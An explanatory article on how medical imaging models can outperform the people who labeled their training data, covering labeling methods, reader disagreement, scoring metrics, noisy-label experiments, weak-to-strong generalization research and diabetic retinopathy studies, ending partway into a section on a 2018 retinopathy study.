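# Medical imaging models that outperform the people who labeled their training data

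## How medical images are labeled, and what it means to beat the labelers

Medical imaging models are programs that take a picture of part of the body, such as a photograph of the retina, a chest X-ray or a scanned slide of prostate tissue, and return a finding or a grade of severity. Developers train most of them by collecting thousands or millions of images, attaching an answer (the training label) to each one, and adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels. The people who supply the labels make mistakes, often many. Some models trained on those labels still agree with an expert panel or a biopsy result more closely than individual human readers do.

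The observation that a model can outperform the people it copies is older than modern AI. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) traces it to a 1954 book by the psychologist Meehl, which compared experts' informal predictions with simple linear models, and to 1970 work by Goldberg, in which models trained to mimic experts' predictions then predicted better than the experts. The usual explanation is that random errors, which vary from reader to reader, tend to cancel when a model learns from many labels. The model still learns the errors that most labelers would make on the same kind of image, because those don't cancel. Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves use the term weak-to-strong generalization when a more capable model outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels it was trained on.

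### Where the labels come from

Many labels come from routine care, where a single reader looks at the image and records a grade. Developers can later use these records for training at almost no cost, while new labels cost more. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for judging whether a hospital should adopt an AI system, puts a radiologist's labeling time at 17 to 27 minutes a case, or about 16 Canadian dollars. The real cost is probably a good deal higher, because that figure assumes a radiologist's hour costs about 45 dollars, roughly what *FLARE* allows for an engineer's. With a single reader, no one else catches the mistakes. For *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, one radiologist graded 1,208 chest X-rays twice, and the two grades fell in the same severity class only 69% of the time.

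Having several readers label each image without discussion and taking the majority vote removes many individual lapses and multiplies the cost by the number of readers. The gain can be large in mammography. Pooled decisions outperformed even the best single radiologist in a paper by Max Wolf and colleagues, according to the abstract on The Living Library. But a majority vote also discards a faint lesion that only one of three readers noticed.

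Software can instead extract labels from the report that a radiologist or pathologist wrote at the time, so no one has to look at the image again. These report-mined labels take almost no effort per image once the extraction rules exist, but developing the rules takes work. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) describes four neuroradiologists spending more than six months on a labeling scheme for brain scans. They found that report labels were very accurate for distinguishing normal scans from abnormal ones.

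Labels taken from reports are less reliable for finer questions, because radiologists write reports for other doctors and leave out what those doctors do not need. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared the labels one radiologist drew from the report summaries of 500 chest X-ray studies with the majority vote of five radiologists looking at the images. Average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain findings. In 101 of the studies, the image readers marked an enlarged heart and the report label did not. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often do not mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. In 65 studies, the report label included fluid around the lungs that the image readers did not mark, partly because the reporting radiologist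 had earlier films and could write that the fluid had "decreased". Some of the disagreement came from the labeling rules, which required report labelers to leave a broad category blank whenever they marked a narrower one. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found a similarly large discrepancy on 1,000 difficult chest X-ray studies.

A newer method is to have radiologists check labels proposed by a language model. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), the model extracted findings from each report, and 17 chest radiologists then looked at the image and agreed or disagreed with the list. This is quicker than labeling from scratch, but because each radiologist saw a proposed answer first, their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent reading would be.

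Students and online crowds can provide new human readings cheaply. *Improving Consensus Scoring of Crowdsourced Data Using the Rasch Model* describes workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, grading retinal photographs for ten cents each after seeing seven example images. The total was $1.40 per photograph including Amazon's commission, which works out to ten workers per image. Such crowds tend to raise false alarms. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, workers with brief training correctly identified 87% of the diseased photographs but only 71% of the healthy ones.

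Adjudication is one of the more expensive ways to label images. Experts first read each image alone, then discuss every disagreement until they settle on one answer. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, adjudicated 3,737 retinal images to tune a model that had more than 1.6 million training images. They wrote that even having US-licensed ophthalmologists relabel the larger set without adjudication would have been "prohibitively expensive". Adjudicated labels are reproducible. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 images, and the four remote panels matched the in-person panel with kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. A panel can still agree on a wrong answer, because one member is persuasive or because the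 photograph does not show the disease.

To avoid relying on anyone's opinion of the image, some studies take the correct answer from a biopsy, a better test or what later happened to the patient. Getting that answer can require an invasive procedure or years of waiting, and studies rarely have it for every patient, because doctors do not biopsy people who look healthy. If a study counts only the patients with a confirmed answer, its accuracy figures can be skewed (verification bias), and if it assumes that everyone else was healthy, it will count missed cancers as correct negatives.

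Studies use expert panels and patient outcomes more often as the reference standard than as training labels. The reference standard is the answer a study treats as correct when it scores models and readers. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it only as the "best available method" for establishing whether the condition is present.

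### Why readers disagree

Krause and colleagues cite kappas of 0.40 to 0.65 between graders of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* quotes a range of 0.24 to 0.63 for chest X-rays. Disagreement is also concentrated in the more serious cases. When three Polish retina specialists graded 335 screening visits for *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, they initially agreed on severity for only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was above mild.

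In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) sort the causes of disagreement between readers into three types. A reader may miss a finding (detection), notice it but judge it too slight to count (thresholding), or see it plainly but give it another name (classification). Two panels of three radiologists each read 1,100 chest X-rays, and the best remedy depended on the cause. Rib fractures are a detection problem, because once one radiologist pointed to the crack, the others almost always accepted it. Counting an image as positive if anyone saw a fracture therefore made the two panels agree more than majority voting did (0.75 against 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa). Fluid in the lungs is a thresholding problem. Alpha for the panels' votes was only 0.30, and discussion raised it to only 0.44.

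Agreement among readers varies enough between tasks that no general figure for "human performance" exists. In 2025, *Multi-Stage Cascaded Deep Learning-Based Model for Acute Aortic Syndrome Detection* reported agreement of 0.92 among three radiologists looking for tears and bleeding in the wall of the aorta, while *Beyond Cancer Detection* reported 0.54 among five experienced breast radiologists judging how strongly normal breast tissue took up contrast dye. A model that averages away random error has much more to gain on the breast task. High agreement does not prove that the readers are right, because readers who share an error also agree.

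### Scoring a model on 100 images

Suppose that, according to the reference standard, 20 of 100 retinal photographs show disease and 80 do not. The model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold, called the operating point, above which a score counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the model classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it classifies as healthy.

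| | Diseased images flagged (of 20) | Healthy images flagged (of 80) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, threshold 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 80% | 90% | 0.65 |
| Model, threshold 0.3 | 19 | 24 | 95% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Human reader | 15 | 2 | 75% | 97.5% | 0.77 |
| Someone who calls every image healthy | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). At the 0.5 threshold, the model agrees with the reference standard on 16 + 72 = 88 of the 100 images. The model flags 24% of images and the reference standard flags 20%, so they would agree on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 65.6% of images by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.656) ÷ 0.344, or 0.65. Someone who calls every image healthy is right on 80 of the 100 but has a kappa of zero, because chance agreement is also 80%.

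For ordered grades, studies often measure agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. On a five-grade scale, confusing the lowest grade with the highest counts 16 times as much as confusing two neighboring grades. Because of this weighting, weighted kappas are not comparable with unweighted ones.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes every model figure in the table except the AUC. It is the fraction of pairs, each with one diseased and one healthy image, in which the diseased image has the higher score. The 20 diseased and 80 healthy images make 1,600 pairs. If the diseased image scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5.

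A human reader has no adjustable threshold and so produces a single pair of numbers, sensitivity and specificity. At the 0.5 threshold, the model found one more diseased patient than this reader but raised six more false alarms, and which result is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The fair test is to move the model's threshold until its specificity matches the reader's 97.5%, then compare sensitivities. Real studies have the same problem. Krause and colleagues set their model to be very sensitive, and for moderate or worse retinopathy it reached 97.1% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity, against about 75% and 98% for three ophthalmologists. On weighted kappa, the model and the ophthalmologists scored nearly the same.

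### Four different claims

"Better than the doctors" can mean that the model beats the average individual labeler, the best individual, the labelers' majority vote, or an adjudicated panel. In Krause and colleagues' study, three ophthalmologists had weighted kappas of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 against an adjudicated panel, their majority vote had 0.87, and the model had 0.84. The model was therefore better than the average ophthalmologist, level with the best one and worse than their majority vote.

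Beating the average is the easiest claim to establish, and under some assumptions it does not even require a reference standard. Xu and colleagues define the average annotator as one picked at random from the group, and prove that this annotator's accuracy cannot exceed

U = √[ (1/K²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ P(labeler i and labeler j agree) ]

where K is the number of labelers and each one counts as agreeing with themselves. The model's accuracy, meanwhile, is at least its rate of agreement with the labelers' vote. If that rate exceeds U, the model is better than the average labeler. Three labelers who agree with one another 80% of the time give U = √0.867, or 0.93, so a model would have to match their vote on more than 93% of images, plus a margin for sampling error. The proof assumes that labelers' correct answers do not run against each other. It also assumes that where the vote is wrong, the model gives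 the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. For a yes-or-no finding, that means being right on over half of the images the vote got wrong, and a model that has absorbed its labelers' shared errors will fail that condition.

No study can show that a model beats an adjudicated panel while the panel is the reference standard. The panel scores 100% by definition, and every disagreement counts as the model's mistake, even when the model is right. The FDA said in its 2007 guidance that a new test that is better than its benchmark will agree poorly with it, that a bad test will too, and that no statistical method can tell the two apart. Showing that a model is better than a panel requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy. The panel-to-panel kappas of 0.92 to 0.96 in the study by Ali and colleagues also suggest a practical ceiling, since a model that scores in that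 range agrees with the panel about as well as a second panel would.

Less obvious versions of the problem are common. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 131 studies of approved eye-imaging systems and found 29 that compared the system with human performance without any further reference standard. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, separate retina specialists set the reference for the images they adjudicated. For the rest, the study accepted the grade on which the model and the regional grader agreed, though both could have been wrong. FDA guidance from 2022 on computer-assisted detection recommends that the clinicians who set the reference not be the ones whose performance the study measures. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus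 Photograph Screening* (2026) used the same three retina specialists in both roles, which favors the specialists.

### Labelers and comparison readers

Studies often compare a model with readers who did not label its training data. In the study by Krause and colleagues, most of the training images had grades from EyePACS, a telemedicine screening network, and some had grades from ophthalmologists or senior trainees. The study compared its model with three board-certified ophthalmologists and the three retina specialists who also formed the panel. It reports no separate score for the EyePACS graders, so the claim that the model surpassed its labelers is an inference.

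How strongly a model's win over comparison readers suggests that it also beat its labelers depends on who those readers were and how they worked. If the readers were more skilled than the labelers, the model very likely beat the labelers too, but a win over less skilled readers shows little. A radiologist whose clinical report supplied a label had the patient's history and earlier films, while a comparison reader usually sees only the image and knows that no patient's care depends on the answer. When each training label combines several people's grades, beating one reader doesn't show that the model improved on the combined label.

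The direct way to test whether a model beats its labelers is to run the labeling process on the test images and score its labels and the model's output against the same reference standard. The 500 X-ray studies that Jain and colleagues used allow something close to this, because each has labels from the report and a vote by radiologists who saw only the image.

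## Digits with deliberately wrong labels: which errors cancel and which are learned

Researchers can't easily measure the damage that wrong labels do in medical imaging, because they rarely know the correct answer for certain. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, comes with the correct answer for every image, so a researcher can make a chosen share of the training labels wrong and score the resulting model against the correct ones. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) did this with a small neural network in *Who Said What*, a paper mostly about combining the grades of individual eye doctors.

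They trained the network on 50,000 of the images and used another 10,000 to tune it. Before training, they gave each label a fixed probability of being replaced by a random wrong digit. They did this only once per experiment, so a 7 mislabeled as a 2 kept that label throughout training, and the only evidence against it came from other images of 7s. If they had drawn new errors on every pass through the data, the network would have seen each image under different labels and could have averaged them.

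When all the training labels were correct, the network misclassified 1.01% of the 10,000 test images. The error rate rose to 2.29% when half the labels were wrong and to 8.23% when 80% were wrong, so even then the network was far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

The training set has about 5,000 images of the digit 7. At 80% corruption, about 1,000 of them still have the label 7, while the other 4,000 are spread over nine wrong digits, about 444 each, so "7" is still the most common label by a wide margin. The margin disappears only when 90% of the labels are wrong and all ten digits become equally common. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, ran a similar test on MNIST and found that accuracy collapsed at 90%, or at 50% when there were only two possible answers.

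### What a bad label is worth

Guan and colleagues also estimated how many bad labels equal one good one. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the truth. With ten equally common digits, the uncertainty to begin with is ln 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A correct label removes all of it. For a label that is right 20% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine digits, the reduction is

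I = ln 10 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln(0.8 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.044 nats

By this measure, 60,000 such labels are worth 60,000 × 0.044 ÷ 2.3, or about 1,148 clean ones. When Guan and colleagues tested this, they got similar results with about 1,000 clean labels. The same formula gives 0.51 nats for a label that is right half the time, so 60,000 of those are worth about 13,300 clean ones. A label therefore loses more than three quarters of its information by the time its accuracy falls to half.

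Yes-or-no labels tolerate less error than digit labels. If half the images show disease and readers are right 75% of the time, each label carries 0.13 nats of information out of a possible 0.69, so it takes about five to match one correct label. Using the five is still worthwhile if they come free from routine care and the correct one requires a panel of specialists.

The exchange rate holds only when errors are random. Suppose a labeler always swaps 3 and 8 but makes no other mistakes. Anyone who knew about the swap could recover every true digit, so the labels still carry the full 2.3 nats of information. But a model trained on them would learn the swap and get every 3 and every 8 wrong.

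### Why the top answer can be better than the labels

Most classifiers learn by minimizing a quantity called cross-entropy. For each training image, the model assigns a probability to every possible label, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the recorded label. Suppose that 70% of readers would call a certain kind of retinal photograph diseased and 30% would call it healthy. If the model gives "diseased" the probability p, its average penalty over many such photographs is

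−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average penalty is 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 0.69 at p = 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7. In general, if a share qₖ of readers would give the answer k, the average penalty −Σ qₖ ln pₖ is smallest when every pₖ equals qₖ. With enough data, then, the model's output approaches P(label given image), the share of readers who would give each answer, and its top answer becomes the one readers would give most often.

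It doesn't matter that only one reader labeled each photograph. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transcendence* that, for a learner with unlimited data, having one randomly chosen expert label each input is equivalent to having every expert label every input. Real datasets are finite and almost never contain the same photograph twice, so in practice the model pools the labels of photographs it treats as similar. One grader's mistake is then combined with the correct grades that other people gave to similar photographs.

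The improvement depends on the model choosing its most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that picks answers at random, in proportion to its learned probabilities, cannot do better on average than the best of its experts. Always choosing the most probable answer works as a majority vote among them. In their chess experiments, models trained on the games of online players rated no higher than 1,000 or 1,300 played at around 1,500 when they almost always chose their top move. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

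A model trained on chess players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in this group's moves in common positions, so they suspect the players disagreed too little for the vote to cancel their errors. Readers who trained at the same hospital and follow the same grading manual may also disagree too little for a model to average away their errors.

The model's top answer is correct exactly when the correct label is the most common one, even if fewer than half the labels are correct. The random errors in the digit labels were spread evenly, but medical grading errors rarely are. If 40% of graders call a photograph moderate, 45% call it mild and 15% call it severe, the model will learn "mild" even if the disease is moderate.

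Zhu and colleagues turned this condition into a theorem. They separate images whose most common noisy label is correct from images whose most common noisy label is wrong, and show that no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee good results on the second group. For a yes-or-no question, the extra error in the worst case is at least half the share of images in that group. Tossing a coin on those images would give the same error, but only someone who knew which images they were could do that. Zhu and colleagues also prove that training on the noisy labels as if they were correct comes close to the best possible guarantee.

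### Ninety easy images and ten hard ones

Suppose readers look for a yes-or-no finding and are right 80% of the time on 90% of the images. On the other 10%, where the only sign of disease may be a tiny red dot that looks like dust on the lens, they are right 30% of the time. The average reader's accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.

A model that perfectly learns what readers say, and gives the most common answer for each image, is right on all of the easy images and none of the hard ones. It scores 90%, well above the average reader. But on the hard tenth, it always makes the error that most readers make, so a patient who would have had a 30% chance of a correct reading from a reader now has none.

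Suppose a study scores this model against the majority vote of a large panel of similar readers. The panel is wrong on the same hard images, so the model agrees with it every time and scores 100%. Individual readers also score too high, at 79% instead of 75%, because they agree with the panel on 80% of the easy images and 70% of the hard ones. The results would not show that the panel is wrong on one image in ten.

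Pooling works much better if errors are independent, meaning that one reader's mistake on an image doesn't make other readers more likely to make the same one. If three independent readers are each right 75% of the time, the probability that at least two are right, giving a correct majority, is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³, or 84%. The table compares this case with the 90/10 example.

| Readers voting | Independent errors | 90/10 example, all images | Easy 90% | Hard 10% |
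|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 90% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 86% | 94% | 16% |
| 11 | 97% | 90% | 99% | 8% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The two cases are almost the same with three readers, the usual size of an expert panel, and differ greatly only with panels bigger than most studies can afford. Agreement between readers doesn't reveal the shared error either. Two readers with independent errors agree on 62.5% of images, while two readers in the 90/10 example agree on 67%, so the group with the shared error looks slightly more reliable.

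A model's score can also contain information that is missing from its top answer. In the 90/10 example, a perfect imitator gives easy diseased images a score of 0.8 and hard diseased images 0.3. It gives easy healthy images 0.2 and hard healthy images 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% and leaves specificity at 90%. The AUC is 0.99, although the model's top answer is wrong on every hard image. The lower threshold catches the hard diseased images because 30% of readers recognized the disease in them, which puts their score above that of the easy healthy images. If only 10% had recognized it, the hard diseased images would score 0.1, and any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag every healthy patient.

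The share of images whose most common label is wrong varies with the task. Zhu and colleagues estimated it for a collection of small photographs of ten everyday kinds of object, such as animals and vehicles. In the noisiest set of human labels, 40% were wrong, but they estimated that the most common label was wrong for at most about 4% of images. A simple classifier trained on those labels reached 95.7% accuracy. The estimate is rough because it uses their own classifiers to stand in for the true probabilities. The share is probably higher for medical findings, because telling a faint lesion from a speck of dust is harder than telling a cat from a truck, and people who find it hard tend to make the same mistake.

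### Errors that leave no trace in the image

The 90/10 example assumes that the model can distinguish the hard images from the easy ones. Suppose instead that readers make most of their mistakes at the end of a long shift, and nothing in a photograph shows when it was graded. The model then pools the hard images with easy ones that look the same. In the pool, 75% of the labels are right, so the model's top answer is right for 100% of the images. The error rate and the distribution of errors over the images are the same as before, but now nothing visible predicts the mistakes.

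A model can avoid learning an error that most labelers make on a group of images if it cannot distinguish that group from other images. The pattern that sets the group apart might be absent from the pixels, or too complicated for a small model to represent. The model might also start from features learned on other data that make the true finding easier to pick out than the labelers' mistake.

A large network that trains for long enough can memorize each photograph's label, right or wrong. It then no longer pools similar images, so the random errors stop canceling. Zhu and colleagues saw this when they trained all the layers of a 50-layer network on photographs with noisy labels, and its accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise. They then froze networks already trained on other data or without labels, and trained only a simple classifier on top. Accuracy barely changed as the noise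 increased, because the classifier has too few adjustable numbers to memorize individual photographs and the bad labels can't change the frozen networks. Stopping the training early also limits memorization.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The term weak-to-strong generalization comes from a 2023 OpenAI paper of the same name by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. AI systems more capable than people were not available to study, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained this supervisor on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

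Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's errors cost it nothing. In their one experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of test photographs right. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a model that had learned to represent images without any labels. It scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so the PGR was 7.6 ÷ 18.3, or about 42%.

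On a set of 22 language tasks, a version of GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap. When the task was to predict which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, models trained this way usually recovered only about 10%.

These gains need a different explanation from the digit experiment. A supervisor model has fixed parameters and labels the same input the same way every time, so its label is always the most common one for that input, even when it is wrong. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data the student should copy its supervisor perfectly and do no better. The student outperforms its supervisor only because it copies imperfectly and most of what it fails to copy is mistakes. A medical dataset with a single, consistent grader is closer to this situation than to the digits, and one with dozens of graders partly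 resembles both.

An experiment in the paper's appendix separates the effects of random and systematic errors. The researchers took the internal features that a language model computes for science questions and trained a simple classifier, the supervisor, on only some of them. A student trained on the supervisor's labels could use all the features, so it was able to reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes. It learned to do so and ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random, and a student trained on those was substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of one of the weak supervisors. The student reached about that supervisor's original accuracy but no higher, because the random errors canceled while the student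 still learned the systematic ones.

A model copies its supervisor almost completely when the input includes the supervisor's answer. In another test, Burns and colleagues added to every question a sentence stating what the supervisor thought, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Medical images can contain similar clues, such as the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

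In the main language experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students learned fewer of them, even though larger models can represent more complicated patterns and should find copying easier. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller models when training data is limited. If so, a student's size matters less than whether the mistakes are simple to express in terms of what it has already learned. Human readers' mistakes may be easier to copy, because some of them, such as overlooking everything below a certain size, follow a simple rule.

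Training time also mattered. When the student was far more capable than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once, so it was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing individual examples. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak required correct answers. Changing the training objective to also reward the student's confident predictions when they contradicted the label partly solved the problem. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

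### When students copy: results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to turn these observations into theory. Much of it builds on a bound from 2024, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how far the student's outputs remain from the supervisor's labels after training, and ε is a leftover term that must be small for the bound to be useful. If a student reproduces its labels exactly, the misfit is zero and the bound guarantees no gain. The analyses behind the bound often assume that the student can represent the truth. A student that lacks the right features will also disagree with its labels, because it is worse than its labelers, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a model has improved on them.

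Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for a simple case, in which the student is a linear model and the score is the average squared error. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part that it can't, which it filters out. The student also has its own error, which it would have even with perfect labels. It beats its supervisor when the part it filters out is larger than its own error. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes.

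The most accurate labelers are not always the best ones to train a model on, because many errors that the model filters out can do less harm than a few that it learns. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by raw accuracy can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, relative to the error that better weighting could remove. Their theorem is for linear models, so it doesn't apply directly to medical imaging models, but Burns and colleagues' results with random and copyable errors suggest the same conclusion.

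Researchers disagree about what prevents a student from copying its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper studies teachers and students of the same type, with no early stopping, and finds that the number of examples the teacher labels still matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) puts more emphasis on the teacher. Its bounds on the student's performance depend on the teacher's accuracy on new data and on how well the teacher's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns against training the student for too long.

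The gains can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied two-layer networks in which the student and teacher differ only in width. For one family of problems, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. For other problems or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) argues that many theories in this area are abstract and do not show that ordinary training would find the better solution.

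*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025), the work closest to medical labels, examines misleading cues. A teacher learns from unbalanced data, such as photographs in which water birds nearly always appear against water, and then labels new photographs for a student. Liu, Dong and Lei mention patient groups and imaging devices as medical sources of the same imbalance. In their theory, the student always beats the teacher, given enough labels, if the uncommon combinations (a water bird on land) are equally rare in the teacher's data and in the new photographs. If the proportions differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference, and it can vanish however many labels the student receives. In one such case, uncommon examples make up 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's, and the two groups are easy to tell apart.

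Experiments with pairs of pretrained vision models on four image collections agreed with the theory, including its least intuitive part. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, training the student on a more balanced set of photographs reduced the student's advantage over the teacher. This is probably because the teacher is least reliable on the uncommon combinations, so a balanced set contains more of its wrong labels, and those labels follow a visible pattern. A hospital could run into the same problem if it adds images from an under-represented group of patients and has them labeled by readers who are poor at reading those images.

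Liu and colleagues found that a second round of training improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. They retrained the student only on the photographs where it was most confident, with a penalty that tolerates disagreement with the label. With an unbalanced teacher and balanced photographs, part of the effect came from dropping uncommon combinations from the training set. Accuracy on the worst-served group still rose on average in all three collections where they could measure it, although dropping those combinations might be expected to hurt the groups concerned.

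All of these results depend on facts about the labelers' errors that a developer usually can't observe. Li and Cai describe two imaginary worlds with identical images, labels from two supervisors and trained students, but different correct answers. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels is worse than that supervisor, and in the other it is better. No analysis of the labels can distinguish the two worlds, however much data there is, because disagreement among supervisors doesn't reveal the errors they share. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues' test of whether a model beats the average labeler needs an assumption about the images that the vote got wrong. A developer can settle the question by getting correct answers for a sample of images. Li and Cai calculate that the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between them remain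 unresolved, not on the size of the student, so a modest sample may be enough even for a very large model.

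## Diabetic retinopathy: trained on routine grades, tested against an adjudicated panel

Diabetes damages the smallest blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The damage can become serious before the patient notices, so screening programs photograph diabetic patients' retinas, typically once a year, and have someone grade the pictures. Guan and colleagues cite estimates from 2015 that nearly 415 million people were at risk and that early detection and treatment can cut the risk of blindness by 95%.

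Most of the studies below use the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which has five grades.

| Grade | What the photograph shows | Usual follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | No lesions | Yearly screening |
| Mild | Only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in vessel walls that look like red dots | Yearly screening |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, for example some hemorrhages (spots of blood) or hard exudates (yellow deposits from leaking vessels) | New examination in six months |
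| Severe | Many hemorrhages in all four quarters of the retina, beaded veins in two quarters, or clearly abnormal small vessels in one | Ophthalmologist within weeks to months |
| Proliferative | Fragile new vessels growing on the retina, or bleeding in front of it | Ophthalmologist within weeks to months |

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) took these follow-up intervals from clinical guidelines. Because the advice changes at moderate disease, studies call moderate or worse retinopathy "referable". The decision can depend on whether one red dot is a microaneurysm (mild disease), a small hemorrhage (moderate disease) or dust on the camera lens.

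Programs also look for diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina. A flat photograph can't show swelling, so graders treat hard exudates near the center as a sign of it. Some programs use other grading scales, which Nakayama (2022) compares. England's grades differ from the five in the table.

### The 2016 model and its majority vote

Gulshan and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained a neural network on 128,175 photographs from the EyePACS network and three Indian eye hospitals. They paid 54 US ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade the photographs, and each photograph received three to seven grades. One grader did 20 images and another did 62,508. (Guan and colleagues later tried modeling individual doctors instead of pooling their grades.)

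The graders for the test images were the board-certified ophthalmologists who had been most consistent when they unknowingly graded the same photograph twice. Eight of them graded 9,963 new EyePACS photographs and seven graded 1,748 photographs from French hospitals, without discussing any of the images. A photograph counted as referable if at least half of its graders judged it referable. The model's AUC was 0.99 on both sets. On the EyePACS photographs, its sensitivity was 90.3% at a threshold that matched the ophthalmologists' usual specificity of about 98%. At a lower threshold, meant for screening, its sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity 93.4%.

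These figures show that the model could reproduce a vote by ophthalmologists on photographs it had not seen. The voters came from the same group that labeled the training images, so the test would score the model as correct when it repeated that group's shared errors. Gulshan and colleagues warned that the model might do worse on "images with subtle findings that a majority of ophthalmologists would not identify", and they called for a test against experts who had not helped to develop it. The eight voters were unanimous on 86% of the non-referable photographs but on only 20% of the referable ones, so many of the diseased images had been misjudged by at least one expert.

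The researchers also tested whether additional grades are worth the money in training and in evaluation. Giving each training photograph more than one grade did not improve the model, as one would expect if the model already pools the labels of similar photographs. They then removed grades from the photographs used to evaluate the model. With one grade per photograph instead of an average of 4.5, the same model's specificity at 97% sensitivity appeared 36% lower.

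### Three retina specialists in a room

In a 2018 study in *Ophthalmology*, Krause and colleagues trained their model on whatever grades they could get and reserved specialists' time for tuning and testing.

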